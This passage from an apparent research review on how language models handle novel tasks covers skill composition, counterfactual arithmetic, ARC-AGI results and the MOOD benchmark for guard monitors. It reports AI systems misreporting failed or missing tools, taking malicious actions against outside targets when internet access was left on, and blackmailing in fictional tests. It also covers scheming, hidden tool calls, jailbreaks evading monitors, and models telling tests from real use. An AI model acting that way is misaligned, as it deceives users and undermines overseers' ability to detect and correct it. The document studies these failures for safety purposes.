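The answer is $x^2 + 1$. Finding it requires extending an idea about whole numbers to polynomials. Sun and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other, so OMEGA's compositional problems demand more than the letter puzzles do. In this case, reinforcement learning on the two separate skills did not improve accuracy on problems that combined them.

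Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. As problems of a single type became more complex, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models may have failed partly because they did too little calculation. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers about the rank of a matrix, the share of explicit calculation fell from about 65% on the easiest problems to below 40% on the hardest, as guesses replaced it. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so these scores no longer show what the best models can do. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are still useful evidence about the effects of briefly training a model on separate skills.

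### Whether reinforcement learning can teach combinations

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Ni and colleagues derived a limit that favours the second view. Let $Q$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly before training. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the original model, the best possible result has a probability of success of

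$$\frac{Qa}{(1-Q) + Qa}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

If $a$ is 1,000, a success rate of 1% rises to 91%, but a rate of one in a million rises to only 0.1%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of training cannot discover new solutions. But the formula describes an ideal policy and treats each prompt separately, whereas training a real network on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Training on problems that the network occasionally solves may therefore raise its success rate on problems that it never solved before.

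In their experiments with arithmetic in zoo and school settings, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations and measured whether at least one of 128 attempts was correct. Within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent but did not improve this measure. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved the measure on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the original model had almost always failed. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too far beyond what the model could already do.

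Such results concern longer problems as well as new combinations. To separate the two, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. It represents each solution as a tree showing which calculations feed into which. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems whose trees had shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones and continued to struggle when the deep part was on the right, as in $a - (b - (c - d))$. The arrangement of the steps therefore affected success even when the number of steps was the same.

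In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked what a model must know before reinforcement learning can help it combine skills. They wrote biographies of fictional people and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two skills, recalling facts from its training data and reading new facts in the prompt. Composite questions required both. The prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to recall who that editor's business partner was.

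After fine-tuning on the separate skills, the model answered 28% of composite questions whose sequence of relationships was new. Reinforcement learning on other composite questions nearly doubled its accuracy. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalize well after the same training. The improvement remained when the researchers allowed up to 512 attempts per question, which suggests that reinforcement learning did more than make the model produce answers it could already reach more often.

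Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a model directly on worked answers to composite questions. They emphasize that its accuracy fell from 90% on familiar sequences of relationships to 18% in their hardest test. But that test used relationships that had appeared in none of the training questions. New sequences of familiar relationships are a purer test of compositional novelty, and the model still scored 76% on those.

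*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on problems that chained together several calculations, so that the model had to carry intermediate results forward. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts produced substantial gains when fine-tuning had included worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it produced none, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper notes a tension with earlier work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

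### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is probably how often the model succeeded before reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues' model already answered about a quarter of the new composite questions, so training had many correct answers to reinforce. In *Select and Improve*, a model that had never seen two parts joined had to join at least three from the start. If it almost never reached a correct final answer, it had almost nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since practice helped most when it was slightly too hard.

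Whether the model practises skills separately or together also matters. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using 24 operations on strings of text. After fine-tuning on worked three-step problems, their model solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount of reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%.

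They then removed eight operations from the reinforcement learning data and tried adding them back. Isolated exercises in these operations did not generalize well to longer problems, but problems that combined them with other operations largely restored performance. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. Sun and colleagues had trained their model only on separate skills, so their weak results are unsurprising given these findings.

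Longer problems are also harder because they have more chances for a mistake, so a fair test of novelty has to compare seen and unseen combinations of the same length. Kong and colleagues did this in another experiment.

| Type of problem | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, seen combinations | 91% | 99% |
| Two steps, new combinations | 30% | 67% |
| Three steps, seen combinations | 83% | 98% |
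| Three steps, new combinations | 22% | 55% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled accuracy on the new combinations. But the model still did much worse on them than on familiar combinations of the same length, so novelty itself made them harder.

Kong and colleagues offer a theory of when a new combination should work. They treat a solution as a set of modules, some of which carry out operations while others pass results between steps. They prove that the modules can fit together without contradiction, even in a new overall arrangement, if the training data included compatible examples of every local connection the new problem requires. The proof assumes that the model has correctly separated the modules during training, which requires strong conditions on the data.

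The idea helps explain several results. The pair withheld in DataAlchemy applied the same operation twice in a row, which never happened in the training data. Ni and colleagues' training data had no examples of one operation feeding into the other until the researchers added mixed problems. The two-part examples in *Select and Improve* showed the model how to carry a result from one part to the next, a step it could then repeat in longer chains.

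It also weakens the counting argument. With 1,000 skills, a web-scale corpus can contain only about 2% of the sets of five, but it can contain every pair millions of times. If a model mostly needs examples of how neighbouring skills connect, the corpus prepares it for far more combinations than the corpus contains. But rare pairs may be missing from real text, and some tasks require three or more skills to interact at once.

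### From small models to frontier models

The most dramatic failures come from small models that learned only two operations. Two operations can form only four ordered pairs, so withholding one pair removes a quarter of them. On the web, a common skill such as adding numbers appears alongside many subjects, such as recipes, tax rules and football scores. A network trained on that variety should be more likely to learn addition as a reusable skill.

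Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on their letter puzzles and found similar trends. Before fine-tuning, these models answered the puzzles at random, so pretraining had not taught them the operations in the form the puzzles used. The models learned the operations from the same narrow set of examples as the small models. So when a company fine-tunes a model on a few examples of an in-house procedure, broad pretraining may not make the new skill flexible. The result is weaker evidence about how models combine skills they acquired from varied text.

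*Composition-RL* (2026) provides better evidence about those skills. It used pretrained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. After reinforcement learning on unjoined problems, the models solved between 40% and 70% of three-problem chains. After training on two-problem chains instead, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 40% to 69%, and the 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 58% to 78%.

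Even without that special training, these models scored far above the small models' 0%. Their mistakes could also come entirely from the individual problems rather than from combining them. A model that solved each problem 74% of the time would solve three in a row about 40% of the time if its errors were independent.

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, published in August 2026, tested models much closer to the current frontier, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared how well each model used a skill alone with how well it used the same skill in a task that required several. Every frontier model did worse in the combined tasks, by 4% to 10%, with the largest losses in planning. Models lost accuracy even on logic problems, which some solved almost perfectly in isolation.

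As the tasks combined skills in more demanding ways, the three largest models lost only a few points, while smaller ones lost more. These losses were modest compared with the collapse in DataAlchemy, and newer models may lose even less.

It is also unclear how much of this loss is due to novelty. A task with several parts is longer and gives the model more to keep track of, even if that exact combination appeared many times in training. Separating these effects would require comparing seen and unseen combinations of equal difficulty, as Kong and colleagues did. For the leading commercial models, only the developers have the data needed for this comparison.

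## New tasks posed in familiar words

The problem 47 + 35 looks the same in base 10 and base 9, but the answer is 82 in base 10 and 83 in base 9. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. Seven plus five makes one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1.

A task can be described as a mapping from inputs to correct answers. A task is new if its mapping was missing from training, even if the inputs look ordinary. This is the reverse of covariate shift, in which only the inputs change.

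### Two tasks with the same inputs

Suppose a model has learned base-10 addition and then receives sums that it should work out in base 9. Both sets of sums use only the digits 0 to 8 and come from the same distribution, and no question mentions its base. Let $s$ be any novelty score computed from the input. Draw a sum $X$ from the familiar task and, independently, a sum $X'$ from the new one. Because $X$ and $X'$ have the same distribution, exchanging them changes no probabilities:

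$$P(s(X') > s(X)) = P(s(X) > s(X'))$$

These two probabilities and the probability of a tie add up to 1. The AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s(X') > s(X)) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s(X') = s(X)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No score can do better than guessing. The proof also covers scores based on the model's features, confidence or answer text, because the model computes all of these from the input. Random sampling doesn't help either, because the randomness doesn't depend on which task the user had in mind.

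Dates present the same problem. An American who writes 03/04/2026 usually means March 4, while a British writer usually means 3 April. If nothing else in the message shows where the writer is from, no score computed from the message can show that the model picked the wrong reading. The system needs other information to detect the error, such as a correction from the user.

If a fraction $q$ of the base-9 questions name their base and the rest are indistinguishable from base-10 questions, the best possible AUROC is $(1+q)/2$, so the gain over chance is proportional to $q$. When one base-9 question in ten names its base, the best possible AUROC is 0.55.

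### When the prompt states the task

People usually state the task in a language model's prompt. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested arithmetic with a prompt that named the base, listed its digits and asked for a sum. Switching this prompt from base 10 to base 9 changes the base's name and removes one digit from the list.

The two sets of inputs are now different, so the proof no longer applies. A rule that searches for the phrase "base-9" would separate them perfectly, but whoever writes it would have to know in advance that this phrase matters. With a general novelty score, any separation depends on a few tokens in otherwise identical prompts, and a score that averages over tokens, as perplexity does, dilutes their effect. The phrase is also not especially unusual, since many web pages discuss number bases.

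Being able to detect the change is also a poor guide to whether the model can handle it. "Base 8" is as easy to spot in a prompt as "base 9", yet GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 tests, was far more accurate in base 8.

### Counterfactual tasks

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether models had learned general procedures or only the usual versions of tasks. They wrote a task as $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the "world", meaning the assumptions under which the answer is correct. They kept $f$ the same and changed $w$ from its default, for example by using a base other than 10 for addition or starting Python lists at position 1 instead of 0. They called these altered versions counterfactual tasks.

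GPT-4 was tested on 1,000 two-digit additions in each base. It was also asked which number follows a given one, to check that it understood the base.

| Base | Understood the base | Answer only | Step by step | After 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
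| 16 | 100% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Misreading the instructions can't explain most of the failures in base 9, because GPT-4 could usually give the next number in that base. It was also more accurate in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. The researchers attribute this pattern to how common each base is. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so those bases appear more often in text.

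The base-9 problems may have been harder than the base-10 ones. The team kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so every base-9 problem involved a carry, while some base-10 problems did not. That probably explains little of the gap, since GPT-4 made no mistakes in base 10 when it answered directly. The other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 88% of the time with the normal starting position and 54% with the knights and bishops swapped, where guessing would score 50%.

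Base 9 was not completely new to GPT-4, and Wu and colleagues say they were not trying to find conditions absent from the training data. Their results concern rare tasks and suggest that some tasks are more novel than others.

### Probable tasks and probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Embers of Autoregression* by starting from how language models learn. They argued that a model trained to predict web text should do better when the task is common, the prompt is probable and the correct answer is probable text. They predicted that this would hold even for tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should not matter.

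One test in "Embers of Autoregression" used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable, though the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

The effect of the answer's probability is hard to capture with a novelty score. Both kinds of message look like gibberish until someone decodes them, so telling them apart almost requires solving the problem. Scoring the model's answer may not help either, because if the model drifts towards probable text, its wrong answer can look more ordinary than the right one.

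McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Rare tasks reduced accuracy much less than in the earlier tests. The model formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the usual first letter, though it used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

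The gap reappeared on harder problems. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on the cipher also still depended on the answer's probability, rising from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

### Reasoning models and altered puzzles

Reasoning at length lets a model replace a rare task with common ones. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reused the arithmetic prompt from 2023 and printed worked answers to the sum 66 + 50 in base 7. The working converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to 146 in base 7. A model that can convert between bases and add in base 10 can combine those skills to solve the problem, without a separate skill for adding in base 7. So whether a task is effectively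 new can depend on how much working the model is allowed to write.

A single attempt can also understate what a model can do. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Similar accuracy on the first attempt could go with very different shares of problems solved at least once.

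Longer reasoning helped less when a prompt closely resembled a famous problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) made small changes to competition problems and to classics such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Models including OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell back on the standard solution. Explicitly stating that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi did not always prevent this, because a model could treat the statement as a typo. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made similar changes to elementary-school problems and found that the performance of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high often fell by more than 60%.

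Treating an odd condition as a typo is sometimes sensible, since people do misquote famous puzzles. These prompts are a particularly bad case for a novelty score because text that nearly repeats a well-known puzzle is easy to predict. Perplexity would probably rank it as more familiar than an average request. If so, a perplexity-based detector for these failures could have an AUROC below 0.5.

### How many tasks it takes to learn a new one

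The sixteen worked examples in the base-9 test raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 88% without changing its weights. Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. It raises the possibility that a model trained on enough different tasks develops a general method for learning new ones.

Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence listed inputs $x_k$ with answers

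$$y_k = w \cdot x_k + \text{noise}$$

The weights $w$ define the task. The model never sees them, so it has to predict each answer from the earlier pairs. The researchers varied the number of different tasks, $M$, while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed.

If the training tasks $w_1, \dots, w_M$ are all equally common, the best predictor for them is Bayesian. It works out how probable each training task is, given the examples so far, and averages their weights accordingly:

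$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(w_i \mid \text{examples})\, w_i$$

This predictor can't learn a task outside its list. Suppose the tasks are straight lines through the origin and training contained only slopes of 1 and 3. Given examples from a line with slope 5, the predictor assigns more and more probability to a slope of 3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the Bayesian predictor that is best for those tasks. It did as well as possible on them but could not solve new ones. Above a threshold of roughly 2,900 tasks, the small transformers could solve new tasks because they departed from this predictor and learned much like a model trained on an endless supply of different tasks.

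A "distribution over tasks" can therefore mean either the finite list of tasks that occurred in training or the process from which the researchers drew that list. A task missing from the list still counts as in-distribution under the second meaning if it comes from the same process, like an unseen combination of skills in Arora and Goyal's theory. Below the threshold the list better describes what the transformer had learned, and above it the process does.

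In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test. They drew the training tasks from only part of the space of possible tasks, then tested transformers on tasks from the rest. The new tasks were therefore OOD relative to the process that generated the training tasks, as well as to the list of training tasks. When the training region was varied enough, the transformers also began to solve tasks outside it.

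Still, the new tasks belonged to the same mathematical family as the old ones. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and found that it struggled to learn kinds of functions missing from its training. Instead, it tended to choose the familiar function that best fitted the examples.

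Suppose a model can fit only straight lines and is given three points from the curve $y = x^2$: (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The best-fitting line is $y = 4x - \tfrac{10}{3}$. It misses each point by less than 1, but at $x = 10$ it gives about 37 instead of 100. A detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect the problem. One that compares the line with the example answers might detect it, if the noise is small enough for errors of this size to stand out.

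The threshold of 2,900 doesn't apply to web-scale models, because nobody can count the tasks on the web in the same way. For a model trained on addition only in bases 8, 10 and 16, addition in base 9 could count as a new task. It could also count as a new input to a task the model was trained on, "addition in base $b$".

### Puzzles built to be new

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks to test how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver must apply the same change to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

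The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning entry in the results released on December 4, 2026 solved 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on May 1, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

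By autumn the leading models had nearly perfect scores. The table combines the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks, with results under its standard test setup.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, best listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
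| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The two ARC-AGI-3 columns differ because the setups handle memory differently. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Switching to the alternative raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0% on its low reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on July 29, described a similar jump for GPT-5.6.

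The games were equally new to the model in both setups, so novelty alone can't explain the low scores in the standard one. A model may fail at an unfamiliar task because it loses track of what it has found out. When Astra kept its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which suggests it worked out the rules quickly.

How new the puzzles are again depends on the reference distribution. The test puzzles are hidden, but their format is public, so developers can train systems on puzzles of the same kind. The team that won in 2025 relied heavily on generated training data. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A hidden puzzle may therefore be a new task relative to the puzzles a system was trained on, yet typical of the process that generated them.

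That explanation is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to find the goal as well as the rule. However, outsiders don't know how many similar games the leading developers used in training. ARC Prize describes Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization but does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Faisal reports that a fourth version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

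## New situations for assistants and agents

In one test conversation, a user asks an assistant to create a gym playlist with a given name and three songs. The assistant calls the right tool with the right details, but the tool returns an error. The assistant should tell the user that it couldn't create the playlist, but instead it congratulates them on their new playlist.

That conversation uses common words for a common task, and the important part is the failed call. Situational novelty means that the model's circumstances, such as its tools, its permissions or the stakes, are new to it, even though the inputs may look ordinary.

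No score could detect the base-9 sums that didn't name their base, because the text was the same either way. Here the error message is part of the text, so a score computed from the conversation could in principle reflect it. Other circumstances aren't in the text at all. For example, when an agent is told to delete a folder, its input may not show whether anyone kept a backup.

Frontier models differ in how well they handle broken tools. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a task that would normally need a web search, with the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool in its final message about ten times as often as Astra did. In November, however, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the newer models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their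 work, such as a missing file.

Permissions can matter just as much. The Astra system card also describes simulated cybersecurity exercises, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

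### A restricted training set as the reference

Developers often pair an assistant with a guard model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines whether guard models catch kinds of failure missing from their training, and whether novelty scores help. Existing guard models were unsuitable because their developers had trained them on vast safety datasets. Finding several kinds of failure known to be new to those models would have required a separate research project, and developers would probably train the next generation of guard models on those failures.

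So the team trained its own guard models on data that it controlled. It took prompts from a public collection of conversations with a chat assistant, had a language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to sort the results into safe and unsafe. This produced 85,164 labelled conversations. The benchmark, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests guards on seven kinds of failure that the team kept out of that set:

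- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals
- false reports about missing or failed tools, as in the playlist example
- tool calls that the assistant hides from the user
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant's visible reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection
- extreme flattery
- advice meant to control the user

To check the separation, the team used a language model to search samples of the data for each failure's defining property. The model flagged the property in more than 92% of the conversations in every test set, but for five of the seven failures, it flagged less than 1.5% of the guards' training conversations. The largest overlap was 7.8%, for controlling advice, and the team attributes most of the matches to mistakes by the judging model.

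These failures are therefore OOD relative to the guards' training set. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some are not OOD relative to the pretraining data of the underlying models, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They argue that the relevant reference is the post-training data, because a guard model learns in post-training which behaviour is acceptable. The web has plenty of stories about people who lie about unfinished work, but those stories aren't labelled as behaviour a monitor should flag.

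Anthropic's experience partly supports this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional tests that gave them tools. Nearly all safety training at that time consisted of chats without tool use. The researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible, and that a model tends to fall back on patterns from pretraining where it has had little safety training. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to the safety exercises led to a small but significant improvement, even though the exercises never required the tools.

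Other results in the same paper complicate the argument. Training on chats in which the assistant advised a user about an ethical dilemma, without using tools, improved behaviour in the tool-using tests as much as a training set 28 times larger that closely imitated those tests. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Those texts resemble pretraining data, so post-training examples are not the only source of what a model treats as acceptable. Training data can also prepare a model for situations that look very different from that data. MOOD's restricted set is a good reference because the researchers know what it leaves out, but a guard won't necessarily fail on inputs missing from it.

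### What the monitors caught

Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind, then measured recall on each type of failure. They combined the guard's score with perplexity, with Mahalanobis distance, or with an average of the two:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the new failures did not influence the choice. They also tested an ensemble of five guards, using the highest of their scores. The table shows recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B.

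| Type of failure | Guard alone | Five guards | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
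| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both novelty scores raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% across all failures, including the familiar ones in the first row. Over the seven new ones alone, recall rose slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%.

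The improvement came almost entirely from four of the seven. Flagging conversations at random would give a recall of 1% at this threshold. The monitor with both novelty scores did worse than that on insecure code and on false reports about tools, and only slightly better on hidden tool calls.

The ensemble did worse than a single guard on average. Feng and colleagues found that its members' outputs were highly correlated. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labelled conversations, so there was little to make their outputs differ.

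A false positive rate of 1% may also be too high for a busy service. When the team halved the rate to 0.5%, adding both scores raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

### One surprising token in two hundred

Perplexity works poorly on tool failures partly because it averages surprise over the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, and the only unusual one is the first word of a cheerful report after an error message. Let its surprise be 8 nats higher than that of an ordinary token in its place. (A nat is the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural, and 8 extra nats make a token about 3,000 times less probable.) The average surprise rises by 8/200, or 0.04 nats, so perplexity is multiplied by

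$$e^{8/200} \approx 1.041$$

A perplexity of 20 rises to 20.8, an increase of about 4%. Ordinary conversations probably differ by much more than that. If the logarithm of perplexity is normally distributed among safe conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold that flags 1% of them will flag only 1.4% of conversations with the surprising token.

Flattery is easier to detect because it affects many words. If 60 of the 200 tokens each add 1.5 nats, perplexity rises by 57%, and the same threshold flags about 20% of the conversations. The team's plots of individual tokens fit this explanation. Many tokens in a flattering reply had high perplexity, but very few did in a conversation about a missing tool.

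The same surprising token would raise perplexity less in a longer transcript, and by only 0.04% in an agent's log of 20,000 tokens. A developer could instead score each text by its most surprising token, but rare names and typos would then cause many false alarms.

The team's version of Mahalanobis distance avoids this averaging by using only the guard's internal representation of the last token, which can include information from all earlier tokens. When the researchers averaged the representations of all the tokens instead, recall on hidden tool calls fell from 8.5% to 1.3%. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because taking the largest value of each feature across the conversation, which involves no averaging, gave recall of only 0.1%.

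The guard's features are probably part of the problem. Training taught the guard to separate safe chats from unsafe ones, much as the small network in an earlier example learned to separate cats from trucks but not from dogs. In a plot of the largest Qwen2.5 guard's representations, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, as did flattery and controlling advice. Conversations about tools and code lay well away from the line, and Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on them. But recall on these conversations started near zero, and on insecure code, for example, it rose from 0.0% to 3.2%.

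### Harmless novelty

Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. To measure how often monitors wrongly flag them, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The monitor using Mahalanobis distance had caught 2.7% of the false reports about tools.

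Feng and colleagues reply that developers can easily update the detector to count a harmless group as familiar. When they added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, the false positive rate fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

A simplified calculation shows how so few examples can be enough. Suppose the reference data contains 40,000 conversations, and Swahili ones differ from the rest in a single direction, by $D = 100$ standard deviations. If they make up a small fraction $f$ of the data, the variance in that direction grows by a factor of about $1 + fD^2$. Adding 20 Swahili conversations makes $f$ about 1/2,000, so the variance grows by a factor of about 6. The change of language then adds about 1,700 to the squared distance, down from 10,000.

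The same adjustment makes everything else in that direction look more familiar, including unsafe conversations in Swahili, which MOOD doesn't test. A similar problem could arise if a developer added honest reports of failed tool calls to the reference data. Failed calls would stop looking novel, and because a dishonest report differs from an honest one by only a few words, the guard would need labelled examples of both to tell them apart.

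Correcting a monitor for harmless novelty also requires someone to recognize each new group and confirm that it is harmless, which is easier for a language than for an unusual office procedure. Even after the correction, the monitor flagged safe Swahili conversations more than seven times as often as familiar ones.

Another method avoided most of this drawback. The team asked an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that a conversation met a written set of principles, then combined its answer with the guard's score. Average recall rose to 41.2%, and the false positive rate on Swahili was 1.1%. But the method was unreliable across models and slightly reduced average recall for the smallest Qwen2.5 guard.

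### Larger guards and more varied training

Feng and colleagues also argue that adding novelty scores to a guard helps more than giving it 20 times as many parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both scores had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard with 32 billion parameters and neither score.

That narrow lead depends on one of the seven new failures, scheming, where the small guard beat the large one by 11 points even without novelty scores. On the other six, the large guard averaged 29.1% and the small guard with both scores averaged 27.6%. With Gemma 2, the 2-billion-parameter guard reached 34.8% with both scores, below the 40.4% that the 27-billion-parameter guard reached without them. The team suspects that its settings did not suit the largest Gemma model, but better settings would presumably have widened the large guard's lead.

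The evidence is stronger for a more modest conclusion, that novelty scores are worth adding to a guard of any size. Combining the two raised average recall for all six models tested, by 0.4 to 7.5 points.

More varied training data is an alternative to novelty scores. For each of the seven new failures, the researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on the original data and the other six, then tested it on the one left out. Recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both novelty scores. Recall was 41% on hidden tool calls and 31% on false reports about tools, far higher than any novelty score had achieved.

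Much of this improvement came from similarities between the test sets. Training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on false reports about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To isolate the benefit of variety, the team trained a separate guard on each added failure and counted a conversation as caught if any of these guards flagged it. The guard trained on all six failures did much better than the separate guards combined on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%), but about the same or worse on most of the other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on variety alone.

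Labelled examples of a related failure still worked best against deception about tools. None of the other test sets closely resembled insecure code, and the guard trained on six failures caught only 1.9% of it.

### Telling tests from real use

MOOD's researchers had to construct a set of failures they knew to be new, but a deployed assistant can meet situations unlike its developer's tests in ordinary use. Some of the evidence comes from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which nine frontier models distinguished tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, with an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

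An AUROC of $A$ puts a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts:

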